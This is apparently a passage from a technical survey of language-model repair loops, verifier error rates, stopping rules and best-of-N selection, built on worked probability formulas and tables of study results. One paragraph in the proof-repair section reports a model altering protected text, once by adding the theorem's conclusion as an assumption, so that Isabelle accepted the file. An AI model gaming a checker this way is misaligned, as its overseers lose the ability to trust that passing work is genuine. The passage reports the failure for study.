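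Arimbur also reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than resampling. But repair stopped at the first success, while resampling drew five programs for every problem. For Llama 3.3 70B, those 820 programs took 231,000 tokens, or about 280 each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, and its first drafts had passed as often as those in the table, it would have needed fewer than 80,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

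Repair has a clearer advantage when the error message contains information the first prompt left out. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none of 50 competition problems at first, but solved eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial failures partly to the required input and output format. If a model misunderstands the format, its new drafts will probably repeat the mistake, but an error message can reveal it.

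In *Is Three the Magic Number?*, Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect. They ran OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes and repairs code, with and without the test cases in its first prompt. When the first prompt left out the tests, the first repair raised the completion rate by an average of 871%, compared with 4.6% when the prompt included them. Most of the 871% gain came from information that the first prompt could have included.

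### How the gains shrink

Kiecker and colleagues measured the effect of up to ten repairs in six workflows, each with three models. The table shows the average percentage increase in the completion rate over the previous round:

| Workflow | Task | 1st repair | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | Writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 |
| CASCADE | Writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
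| INTERVENOR | Writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | Writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| The same, no tests in first prompt | Writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| LDB | Translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain in every workflow. With the same tool, different models improved along similar curves, even when their first drafts differed greatly in quality. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the feedback and the loop affects repair more than the choice of model does.

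A flattening curve doesn't show that the feedback has stopped being useful. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 60% chance of success on each attempt and the other half a 2% chance. The first attempt solves 31% of all tasks, and the next four add about 13, 6, 3 and 2 percentage points, because most of the easy tasks are soon solved. Resampling without feedback would produce the same curve. In Verma's experiment, the gains approached zero by the seventh retry whatever the prompt contained. Kiecker and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.2, which may have made later repairs more repetitive.

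Some tasks benefit from more rounds. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models repair software packages that would build on one type of processor but not another. In one direction, GPT-5 had repaired 36.8% of 163 packages after one round, 48.5% after two and 63.2% after three. The third round added more than the second, possibly because a build can stop at its first error, so the next error appears only after a repair. The benchmark allowed three rounds and didn't compare them with fresh attempts.

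Gains in proof repair could likewise come from either the feedback or the extra attempts. *CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 12 broken proofs in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and ran each task three times. A repair counted as valid if Isabelle accepted it and the model had changed nothing outside the proof. In a single attempt, the model produced 22 valid repairs out of 36 without the error message and 24 with it. With up to four attempts, and the error message shown each time, it produced 31.

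Woodcock and colleagues caution that their loop combines extra samples with feedback, so the experiment can't show which caused the improvement. Their results for each proof allow a rough estimate. In the single attempts without an error message, five proofs succeeded in all three runs, two succeeded twice, three succeeded once and two never did. If four independent attempts had the same success rates, the expected number of valid repairs would be:

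3 × [5 + 2 × (1 − (1/3)⁴) + 3 × (1 − (2/3)⁴)] ≈ 28

Extra attempts alone could therefore explain about six of the nine additional repairs, although rates based on three runs are very uncertain. One proof does suggest that feedback helps. It failed in all six single attempts, with or without the error message, but the loop repaired it in two of three runs.

The loop also introduced a new kind of failure, in which Isabelle accepted a file even though the model had changed protected text. This happened in three of the loop's runs and in three runs of a variant that withheld the first error message. In one case, the model had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption. A separate program that compared the files caught all six. When the model could return only the proof, it produced 29 valid repairs and no such violations.

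### Judging well and advising badly

A verifier's verdicts can be accurate even if its advice is poor. In *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, Reux, Acher and colleagues (2026) studied verdicts and advice using 100 requests to alter drawings made in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. One request was to remove the teeth from a shark. If a generator removes the fins instead, a compiler can't detect the mistake. Eight people rated the results after each of up to five rounds.

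One verifier gave fairly accurate verdicts but no advice. It returned only a score for how similar each drawing was to versions that people had already rated as perfect. With Gemini 3 Flash as the generator, this produced the best result, raising the number of perfect drawings from about 75 to 85. It helped mainly by stopping the loop when a drawing was right. Like the earlier loops that stopped at the known correct answer, it relied on information that a real user wouldn't have.

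The weaker generator, Qwen3-VL-30B, needed advice as well. It started with 20 to 24 perfect drawings and reached only 28 to 30 with the similarity score. It did about as well with a control that always returned the same sentence, which said the change had not yet been applied and asked for it to be made. Detailed comments from Gemini raised the total to between 33 and 36. The fixed sentence made Gemini's own drawings worse because Gemini had to revise correct ones too.

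Reux and colleagues also examined 138 revisions by hand. Some comments were wrong, and others were correct but didn't help. These described the fault vaguely, gave no guidance, covered only some of the problems, or criticised the drawing in general without addressing the request. Even a good comment could fail if the generator couldn't act on it. Qwen often reformatted the code or shifted the whole picture without making the requested change.

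### What makes feedback usable

Suppose a function should return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The report on a failed program could contain up to four pieces of information:

- **Verdict:** the program is wrong.
- **Counterexample:** for the list 5, 5, 3, it returns 5 instead of 3.
- **Location:** line 4 sorts the list without removing duplicates.
- **Direction:** remove the duplicates before sorting.

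As the Blocksworld results suggested, telling a model where its error is seems to help most when the rest of the draft is sound. Repair rates for different kinds of error also fit this pattern. On HumanEval, Arimbur's models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with a syntax error and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong answer. An undefined-name error identifies the missing name, while a failed test often shows only that something is wrong. Undefined names may also be easier to fix.

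A counterexample works best when the model also sees the program it refutes. In İşcan's study, models given test results without the program solved fewer cases than they did by drafting afresh. A suggested direction can also counter anchoring if it points to a different approach, and the generator may be able to find such a direction itself. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to interpret the error and identify its cause before fixing it, the gain from two repairs rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percentage points, though some of that difference may be variation between runs.

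A test run can show whether an output fails and provide a counterexample, but a language model often supplies the explanation of where the error is and how to fix it, and that explanation may be wrong. In the study by Olausson and colleagues, people expressed uncertainty in 7 of their 80 explanations, while GPT-4 never did. It is safer to keep the test results separate from the model's explanation, because the counterexample remains true even if the explanation is wrong.

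## When another revision helps and when it does damage

A repair loop also needs a rule for whether to revise a draft, because revision can break a correct one. Another revision raises the share of correct drafts only if it fixes more drafts than it breaks, and a short calculation can show when that happens.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, describe the loop with four probabilities:

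- r₀ is the false acceptance rate, as a share of wrong drafts.
- r₁ is the false rejection rate, as a share of right drafts.
- a is the chance that a repair makes a wrong draft right.
- b is the chance that a repair makes a right draft wrong.

Let Q be the share of drafts that are right, and suppose the generator revises all of them. The right drafts afterwards are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got fixed:

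Q′ = Q(1 − b) + (1 − Q)a

Subtracting Q gives the gain from one repair:

Q′ − Q = (1 − Q)a − Qb

If a repair fixes a wrong draft with probability a and breaks a right one with probability b, the break-even point is Q = a/(a + b), where Q is the share of drafts that are already right. Another repair helps on average when Q is below that point and does damage when Q is above it. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, break-even is 0.8, so a repair raises the share from 50% to 65% but lowers it from 95% to 87.5%.

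Measurements from real models show how much the starting point matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their answers once without outside feedback. *BiVerify* (2026) presents a method for checking and correcting mathematical answers, and compares it with ProgCo, a rival method that uses program-like checks. The break-even column follows from the two rates before it, and all figures are percentages:

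| Model or method | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Break-even | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 64.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 86.5 | 88.2 |
| ProgCo, mathematics | 45.6 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 71.9 | 49.1 |
| BiVerify, mathematics | 45.6 | 40.3 | 4.1 | 90.9 | 65.7 |

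The two Llama models fixed the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one broke right answers more than three times as often, but its accuracy still rose 25.5 percentage points because it started with few right answers. The larger one started just above the accuracy at which revision breaks as many answers as it fixes, and it lost about one point. BiVerify broke right answers only slightly more often than ProgCo but fixed four times as many wrong ones, so it would still help a generator that was right 90% of the time.

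*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) expresses the same condition as a ratio. To break even, a repair step must fix wrong answers at three times the rate it breaks right ones when the generator is 75% accurate, and at 19 times the rate when it is 95% accurate. A loop that improved a weaker generator can therefore harm a stronger one, even if those rates haven't changed.

How often revision fixes wrong answers and breaks right ones depends on the prompt and the tasks as well as the model. Reitich had two models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after seeing each other's solutions. Llama 3.2 fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones. Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones. In a programming test, revision broke 28 of the 357 programs that had passed their tests, and 100 when the revision prompt also included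 another model's material. A designer who changes the prompt, the model or the mix of tasks has to measure both rates again.

### What the verifier's verdicts reveal

In use, nobody knows which drafts are right, so the loop has to rely on the verifier. The simplest approach is to watch the share of drafts it accepts, but this can differ greatly from the share that are right. The verifier accepts Q(1 − r₁) right drafts and (1 − Q)r₀ wrong ones, which add up to:

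acceptance rate = r₀ + (1 − r₀ − r₁)Q

With r₀ = 0.3 and r₁ = 0.1, the verifier accepts 60% of drafts when half are right and 30% when none are. The factor 1 − r₀ − r₁, here 0.6, measures how well the verifier distinguishes right drafts from wrong ones. If it is zero, the verifier accepts both equally often.

Wu and colleagues warn that the acceptance rate can rise while the share of correct drafts falls. According to the formula, this can happen only by chance if the verifier's error rates stay constant and it accepts correct drafts more often than incorrect ones. It can also happen if repairs produce errors that the verifier is less likely to notice, which raises r₀ during the run.

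Their stopping rule, VRR-Stop, uses the verdicts to estimate the probability that the current draft is right. The estimate starts at the share of first drafts that were right in earlier data, and the rule updates it after every verdict. If the estimate is below break-even, the generator repairs the draft and the rule adjusts the estimate with the formula for Q′. Otherwise the loop returns the draft.

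Suppose the belief is 0.7 and the four rates are those used above. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after one verdict:

after an acceptance: (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

after a rejection: (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.25

The break-even belief is 0.8, so the loop stops after the acceptance, when the belief is 0.875, and repairs after the rejection, when it is 0.25. A repair would lower the first belief to 0.838 and raise the second to 0.525. The verifier's error rates don't affect the break-even point, but they determine how far each verdict moves the belief.

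### What happens when the loop stops at the first acceptance

Most loops don't calculate a belief and simply stop when the verifier accepts a draft. The same four probabilities show how such a loop ends if it has unlimited rounds and every error is independent of the others. Let R be the probability that it returns a right draft when the current one is right, and W the probability when the current one is wrong:

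R = (1 − r₁) + r₁[(1 − b)R + bW]

W = (1 − r₀)[aR + (1 − a)W]

A correct first draft either passes the verifier at once or goes back to the generator, which may keep it correct or break it. A wrong draft can lead to a correct result only if the verifier rejects it. With the same rates as before, the loop returns a correct result for 99.4% of correct first drafts (R) and 48.0% of wrong ones (W). If half of the first drafts are correct, the loop returns a correct result 73.7% of the time.

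Nearly all of the 26.3% of runs that end with a wrong draft also began with one. In 15% of all runs, the verifier accepts a wrong first draft, and in another 11% it rejects a wrong first draft but later accepts a wrong revision. Only 0.3% of runs begin with a right draft and end with a wrong one. Preventing the generator from breaking right drafts would therefore raise the success rate only to 74.1%. Reducing the false-acceptance rate from 30% to 10% would raise it to 88.9%, and with no false acceptances, every run would eventually succeed.

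Damage matters little here because the generator revises only rejected drafts, and the verifier rejects just one correct draft in ten. This loop's main weakness is that it stops too early. One acceptance raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.75, which is still below break-even, so VRR-Stop would require another repair. If the verifier accepts the next draft too, the belief reaches 0.91 and the loop stops. Under this rule, about 91% of runs end with a correct draft. Most of the improvement comes from the second verdict, since the extra repair raises the belief only from 0.75 to 0.775.

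Current agents have verifier error rates similar to those in this example. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, on 89 command-line tasks. Language models identified when each agent first had a complete solution, and the researchers scored that solution with the official tests. The agents then checked their own work by running programs or inspecting files. On average, these checks exposed 61.4% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.3% of the right ones. When a check found no fault, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time.

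Continuing to work after the first complete solution raised the success rate by an average of 25.4 percentage points. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 49.2% to 78.7%. Its first round of checks caught half of its wrong solutions, and it repaired three quarters of those, which accounts for about 19 points of the gain. The rest presumably came from later checks that caught errors the first round had missed, so stopping at the first clean result would have lowered the success rate.

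### How the stopping rule performed

Wu and colleagues tested their rule with small open models. In each round, the verifier, usually the same model as the generator, gave eight verdicts on the current draft. The loop allowed up to five repairs. The researchers estimated a and b from at most 300 labelled examples.

In the main test, Qwen2.5-3B solved 500 school mathematics problems. To stress the loop, the researchers gave the generator an altered copy of the problem during repairs, while the verifier saw the original. In one case, the first draft correctly calculated a charge of $75 from a price per 10 minutes, but the verifier accepted it in only four of eight verdicts. The repair prompt changed 10 minutes to 17, and the generator revised the answer to $40. The verifier accepted this wrong answer in six of eight verdicts.

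The table shows the results in seven settings. "Altered" means that the repair prompt contained a changed problem. The rates a and b come from the first round of repairs, and the last four columns give the share of final drafts that were right. All figures are percentages:

| Setting | a | b | No repair | Five forced repairs | Stopping rule | Keep-best fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, normal | 42.3 | 2.0 | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
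| Qwen 3B, altered | 32.0 | 78.6 | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Qwen 7B, altered | 0.0 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Mistral 7B, altered | 1.4 | 86.2 | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, altered | 5.1 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |
| Competition mathematics | 2.0 | 61.7 | 79.8 | 15.0 | 79.8 | 79.6 |
| Function calls | 14.7 | 61.5 | 81.2 | 37.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 |

With the normal prompt, repair rarely turned a right answer wrong, and five rounds raised the share of right answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. The gain was three points smaller with the stopping rule. With the altered prompt, five rounds lowered the same model's share of right answers from 70.0% to 11.6%, while the stopping rule raised it to 72.2% with an average of 0.72 rounds.

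The paper's headline gain of 60.6 percentage points is the difference between those last two policies. But under the five-repair policy, the generator had to revise every draft, even if all eight verdicts were positive. A plain loop that stopped once most of the verdicts were positive scored 69.0%, which accounts for 57.4 of the 60.6 points. The rule's advantage over making no repairs was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.4 to 4.8, which includes zero.

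Forced repair also explains why a good verifier made no difference in another of the tests, since the loop revised drafts even when the verifier accepted them. The verifier's acceptance rate was 80.5 percentage points higher for right drafts than for wrong ones, yet five forced repairs cut the score from 72.7% to 9.7%. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports the same pattern in code models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In one configuration, three successive rounds of forced revision broke 6, 7 and 22 more programs than they fixed, but the number of solved problems rose when the loop stopped at the first program that worked.

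The altered prompt is an artificial source of damage, since few real loops would give the generator a different problem from the one the verifier sees. But it can't explain all the damage, because forced repair also broke about 62% of correct drafts in the competition mathematics and function-call settings, which Wu and colleagues list separately from the altered-prompt tests. In every setting but the first, the initial drafts were already far above break-even, so the rule could do no better on average than leave most of them alone. The experiments provide good evidence that the rule can avoid harm, but only one example of a substantial gain from repair.

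One result also casts doubt on the model behind the rule. When Wu and colleagues replaced the estimated error rates with the true ones in the main test, the rule's score fell by 2.8 points to 69.4%. If the four-parameter model described the loop accurately, one would expect the true rates to produce decisions at least as good. But the rule considers only the next repair, so it may not be optimal even with perfect inputs.

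### When the verifier barely discriminates

The stopping rule failed badly with Llama 3 8B, reducing the share of correct answers from 80.3% without repair to 22.3%. As a verifier, the model accepted 39% of correct drafts and 36% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

The cause was the method for estimating the verifier's error rates from repeated, unlabeled verdicts. The method assumes that the verifier accepts correct drafts often and wrong drafts less often, and it can't separate the two groups when their acceptance rates are nearly the same. It estimated Llama's false rejection rate at 7.7%, when the true rate was 60.9%. A few rejections therefore counted as strong evidence that a draft was wrong, and the rule triggered repairs that broke correct drafts 94% of the time. The estimate got worse with more data, falling from 27% with 120 samples to 7.7% with 300.

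A large error in an estimate is harmless if it doesn't change the decision. For Mistral, the estimated false acceptance rate was 66 percentage points too low, but the rule scored only 0.3 points lower than with the true rates. In simulations, the estimates led to the wrong choice 18.3% of the time when the verifier discriminated poorly and the expected gain or loss from a repair was small. The figure was 1.4% when the verifier discriminated well or the expected change was large.

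For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, that needs no estimate of the error rates. The loop starts with the first draft as its current best and replaces it only if a later draft receives at least five more positive verdicts, out of eight, than the current best. It returns the current best at the end. With Llama, the fallback scored 79.3%, close to the 80.3% without repair. Keeping the draft with the most positive verdicts, with no required margin, scored 45 points lower.

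The margin of five makes the fallback very conservative. A first draft with four or more positive verdicts can never be replaced, because a later draft would need at least nine and only eight are possible. This protects correct drafts but also keeps many wrong ones, which helps explain why the fallback reached only 81.0% in the setting where five repairs reached 87.5%. Wu and colleagues chose the margin after trying values from zero to eight on the same seven settings, so it may work less well elsewhere.

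Self-Refine also kept its best draft, but without a margin. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) applies a similar idea to formal proofs that don't yet pass. After each revision, the system keeps the new proof only if it judges it more promising than the current best. Without this step, small mistakes can accumulate over many rounds and lead the search away from a correct proof.

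Keeping an earlier draft is useful because later revisions often don't repair the damage done by earlier ones. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked language models as they repaired code that sets up computing infrastructure. Revisions caused a previously passing security check to fail 2,639 times. In 967 of these cases (36.6%), the check passed again later in the same run.

Zhang also trained classifiers to predict from the first answer alone whether revising it is worthwhile, using features such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on yes-or-no questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. But on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the entire gain was lost when the classifier chose which answers to revise. Zhang describes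 these results as exploratory, partly because the records don't show that every classifier was tested on data independent of its training data.

### Error rates that change between rounds

The calculations so far assume that a and b stay the same in every round. If they do, each forced repair multiplies the distance from break-even by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the distance halves with each repair, so a starting share of 50% rises to 65%, 72.5% and 76.3%, approaching the break-even share of 80%. A starting share of 95% falls towards the same level.

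In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive this curve for models that revise without outside feedback. They measured the rates for eight models in a single round and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. Over five rounds, accuracy followed the predicted curves closely and levelled off near the predicted limit. When they changed the initial accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies.

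The first-round rates in Wu and colleagues' experiments give poorer predictions. For Qwen 3B with the normal prompt, they predict that 94% of answers would be right after five repairs, but the measured figure was 87.5%. With the altered prompt, they predict about 29%, but the measured figure was 11.6%. For the normal prompt, one explanation is that the chance of fixing a wrong draft fell from 41.5% in the first round to 3.2% in the fifth. As in the code-repair loops described earlier, the generator fixes the easy errors first.

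The verifier's error rates can also change between rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models checking their own work became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, and so kept revising them. Selection may explain some of this, since a right answer reaches a late round only if the model has already rejected it several times. Either way, a rejection in round five is weaker evidence of an error than one in round one.

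Wu and colleagues also report a run in which the share of right answers rose from 45% to a peak of 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% after six. The researchers had cut the first drafts short with a length limit, so the early repairs could gain a lot by finishing them. From the third round on, they altered the problem in the repair prompt, so the fall doesn't show that repair naturally goes too far.

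Constant rates like those in the worked example can't produce such a peak, because the share of right drafts moves steadily towards break-even from either side. If a + b is greater than 1, the share can overshoot, but it then alternates around break-even in ever smaller swings. The experiment shows how much damage a mid-run change can do, but not how often such changes happen in real loops. The stopping rule missed the peak and scored 69.3%, compared with 86.7% for stopping every run after the second repair, because its estimates came from the first round and didn't reflect the later change.

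### Labels that flip back and forth

A loop can also cycle without settling on an answer. The system in *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) reads clinical notes and decides whether each one documents any of six symptoms, such as rectal bleeding, or a family history of colorectal cancer. These findings can be warning signs of the disease in younger adults. Llama 3.1 8B proposes "yes" or "no" for each finding and quotes evidence for every "yes".

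The verifier first checks by text matching that the quotation comes from the note. The same language model then judges whether the quotation supports the finding. When a symptom is labeled "no", the system searches the note for signs that the symptom is present. In one example, the model had marked abdominal pain as present and quoted a sentence from the note about rectal bleeding. The quotation passed the text match but failed the support check, and the repair changed the label to "no".

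Of 4,033 labels, the verifier sent 367 back for repair. A label left the loop if the verifier accepted it or if a repair left it unchanged, and the limit was five rounds:

| Outcome | Labels |
|---|---|
| Settled with a changed label | 80 |
| Settled with the label unchanged | 226 |
| Still flipping between "yes" and "no" after five rounds | 59 |
| Technical error | 2 |

The system referred the last two groups, 61 labels, to a person. More rounds would probably not have settled the 59. There are only two possible labels, and the verifier can object to both, for instance by rejecting the evidence for a "yes" and then finding a passage that counts against a "no". The model also always chose its most likely output, so a label that returned to an earlier state with the same feedback would repeat the same steps. A loop could detect the repetition and refer the case without using its remaining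 rounds.

The loop helped overall, raising the share of "yes" labels that were right from 76.4% to 84.9%, while the system still detected about 70% of documented findings. By one clinician's labels, the loop corrected 98 labels and made 35 correct ones wrong. Results for individual findings fit the break-even calculation. The loop corrected 43 labels and introduced 8 errors for rectal pain, where 47% of the initial "yes" labels were right. It corrected 2 and introduced 7 errors for diarrhoea, where 94% were right.

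## How verifier errors limit selection among many attempts

A system can sample many attempts and return one that the verifier accepts, often called best-of-N, instead of revising a single draft. Unlike revising, this can't turn a correct draft into a wrong one. But each extra attempt adds a chance of a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, as well as a chance of a correct one.

### Success after N attempts

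Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Two combinations of these matter:

- c = tp is the probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- s = c + f(1 − p) is the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong.

The system makes up to N attempts and returns the first one that passes. It returns a correct answer on attempt k if the verifier rejects the first k − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹, and attempt k is correct and passes, which has probability c. Adding these probabilities for all N attempts gives:

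c + (1 − s)c + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹c = (c/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The factor 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor c/s is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it is the precision ceiling because the probability of success can never exceed it. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) proves that the formula also holds for a system that makes all N attempts and picks at random among those that pass. Picking at random is equivalent to shuffling the attempts and taking the first that passes.

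With p = 0.2, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, c is 0.18 and s is 0.26. The table compares this verifier with a stricter one. Coverage is the probability that at least one attempt is correct, which is the success rate a perfect verifier would give:

| Attempts | Coverage | Lenient verifier (t = 0.9, f = 0.1) | Strict verifier (t = 0.5, f = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 40% |
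| 10 | 89% | 66% | 61% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 86% |

With the lenient verifier, attempts beyond the twentieth add almost nothing. The strict verifier does worse at first because it rejects half of the correct answers, but it does better once there are enough attempts to make up for that. The odds that an accepted answer is right explain the difference:

c / (s − c) = p/(1 − p) × t/f

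The verifier affects the ceiling only through the ratio t/f, which is 9 for the lenient verifier and 25 for the strict one. A false rejection wastes one attempt, which more sampling can make up for, but a false acceptance ends the search with a wrong answer. If f is zero, the ceiling is 100%, which is why resampling works so well with a proof checker and a faithful formal statement. The ceiling is also lower on harder tasks, and at p = 0.02 only 16% of the answers the lenient verifier accepts are right.

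With a single attempt, a filter can only lower the success rate, as it does here from 20% to 18%. Iyengar measured a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults and feature requests from software projects. One agent resolved 32.5% of them in a single attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model first had to approve each patch, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent could not try again. This measure counts returning no patch as a failure, so a user who prefers no patch to a faulty one might still want the filter.

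### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Most studies of best-of-N have assumed an accurate verifier, according to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025). Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the first clear statement of what happens when the verifier makes errors in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier, and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test suites to check whether programs were correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off everything after the decimal point passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the larger suite.

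They then penalized wrong programs. Returning a correct program earned 1 point, returning nothing earned 0, and returning a wrong program lost a fixed number of points. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the score deducted nothing for computing. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts.

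This result is surprising at first, because every attempt at a given task has the same chance of success. If the first attempt is worth making, the hundredth should be too. But tasks differ in difficulty, and a system that is still trying after several rejections is probably working on a hard one. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities for each attempt, assuming that the verifier rejected all the earlier ones:

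| Attempt | Task is easy | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |

From the third attempt on, a false acceptance is more likely than a correct one. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

The right limit depends on the penalty for wrong programs, and the study doesn't estimate how much harm they do in practice. It also covers only tests written by people and assumes these never reject a correct program. Much of the problem came from 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis, where more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

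### Generator strength and false acceptance

Stroebl and colleagues found that some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with an unlimited number of attempts. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, so these models' precision ceilings were below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

Iyengar reports the opposite trend from Stroebl and colleagues because the two papers calculate "false positive" rates differently. Stroebl and colleagues mostly divide the number of wrong programs that pass the tests by the number of accepted programs, while Iyengar divides it by the number of wrong programs. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar's rate rose almost in step with the models' accuracy. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.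 Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier study, despite the opposite trend.

Both trends can hold at once. The next table uses invented but realistic numbers for 10,000 programs from each model and assumes that the tests accept every correct program:

| | Strong model (p = 0.85, f = 0.30) | Weak model (p = 0.10, f = 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong programs | 1,500 | 9,000 |
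| Wrong programs that pass | 450 | 135 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 95% | 88% |

The strong model's wrong programs are 20 times as likely to pass. But its odds of writing a correct program are about 51 times as high, which more than makes up for this.

One likely reason for the higher pass rate is that a weak model's program often fails on ordinary inputs, which any test suite includes, while a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to involve unusual ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same effect with language models as verifiers, and it makes filtering more useful for weak generators. When GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem from each of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%. With strong generators, GPT-4o sometimes helped no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, since neither improved the results much.

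When a verifier returns a score, adjusting the threshold for each model can stop it from accepting more of a larger model's wrong answers. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers, on answers to mathematics problems from a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger version's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each version so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given the larger version's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A test suite that only passes or fails a program can't be adjusted this way because it has no threshold.

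A verifier's error rate on one generator can't be assumed to hold for another. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) adds that researchers should measure it on the generator's own mistakes, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random or artificial errors and still miss the ones that generator tends to make.

### Why voting stalls while coverage rises

Many tasks have no tests, but a system can still use majority voting, which chooses the most common answer among its attempts. Iyengar compared the accuracy of majority voting with coverage on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

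Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of attempts grows, a vote among them settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 1,000 attempts will almost certainly choose the wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the right answer would win nearly every vote. More attempts therefore help on some problems and hurt on others, and overall accuracy levels off at the share of problems where the most common answer is right.

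Bay and Yearick compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, with voting on 500 MATH problems, using 256 attempts per problem from a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so in more than half of the vote's successes, the right answer won without a majority because the wrong answers were scattered. On easier school problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% with voting.

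A model can also compare the candidate answers instead of counting them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. On programming problems, accuracy levelled off as the model made more comparisons, whatever the number of candidates. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, the model's choices remained significantly less accurate than a perfect selector's. With 128 candidates per competition problem, one comparison method reached a peak accuracy 8 percentage points higher than another.

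### When more judges lower precision

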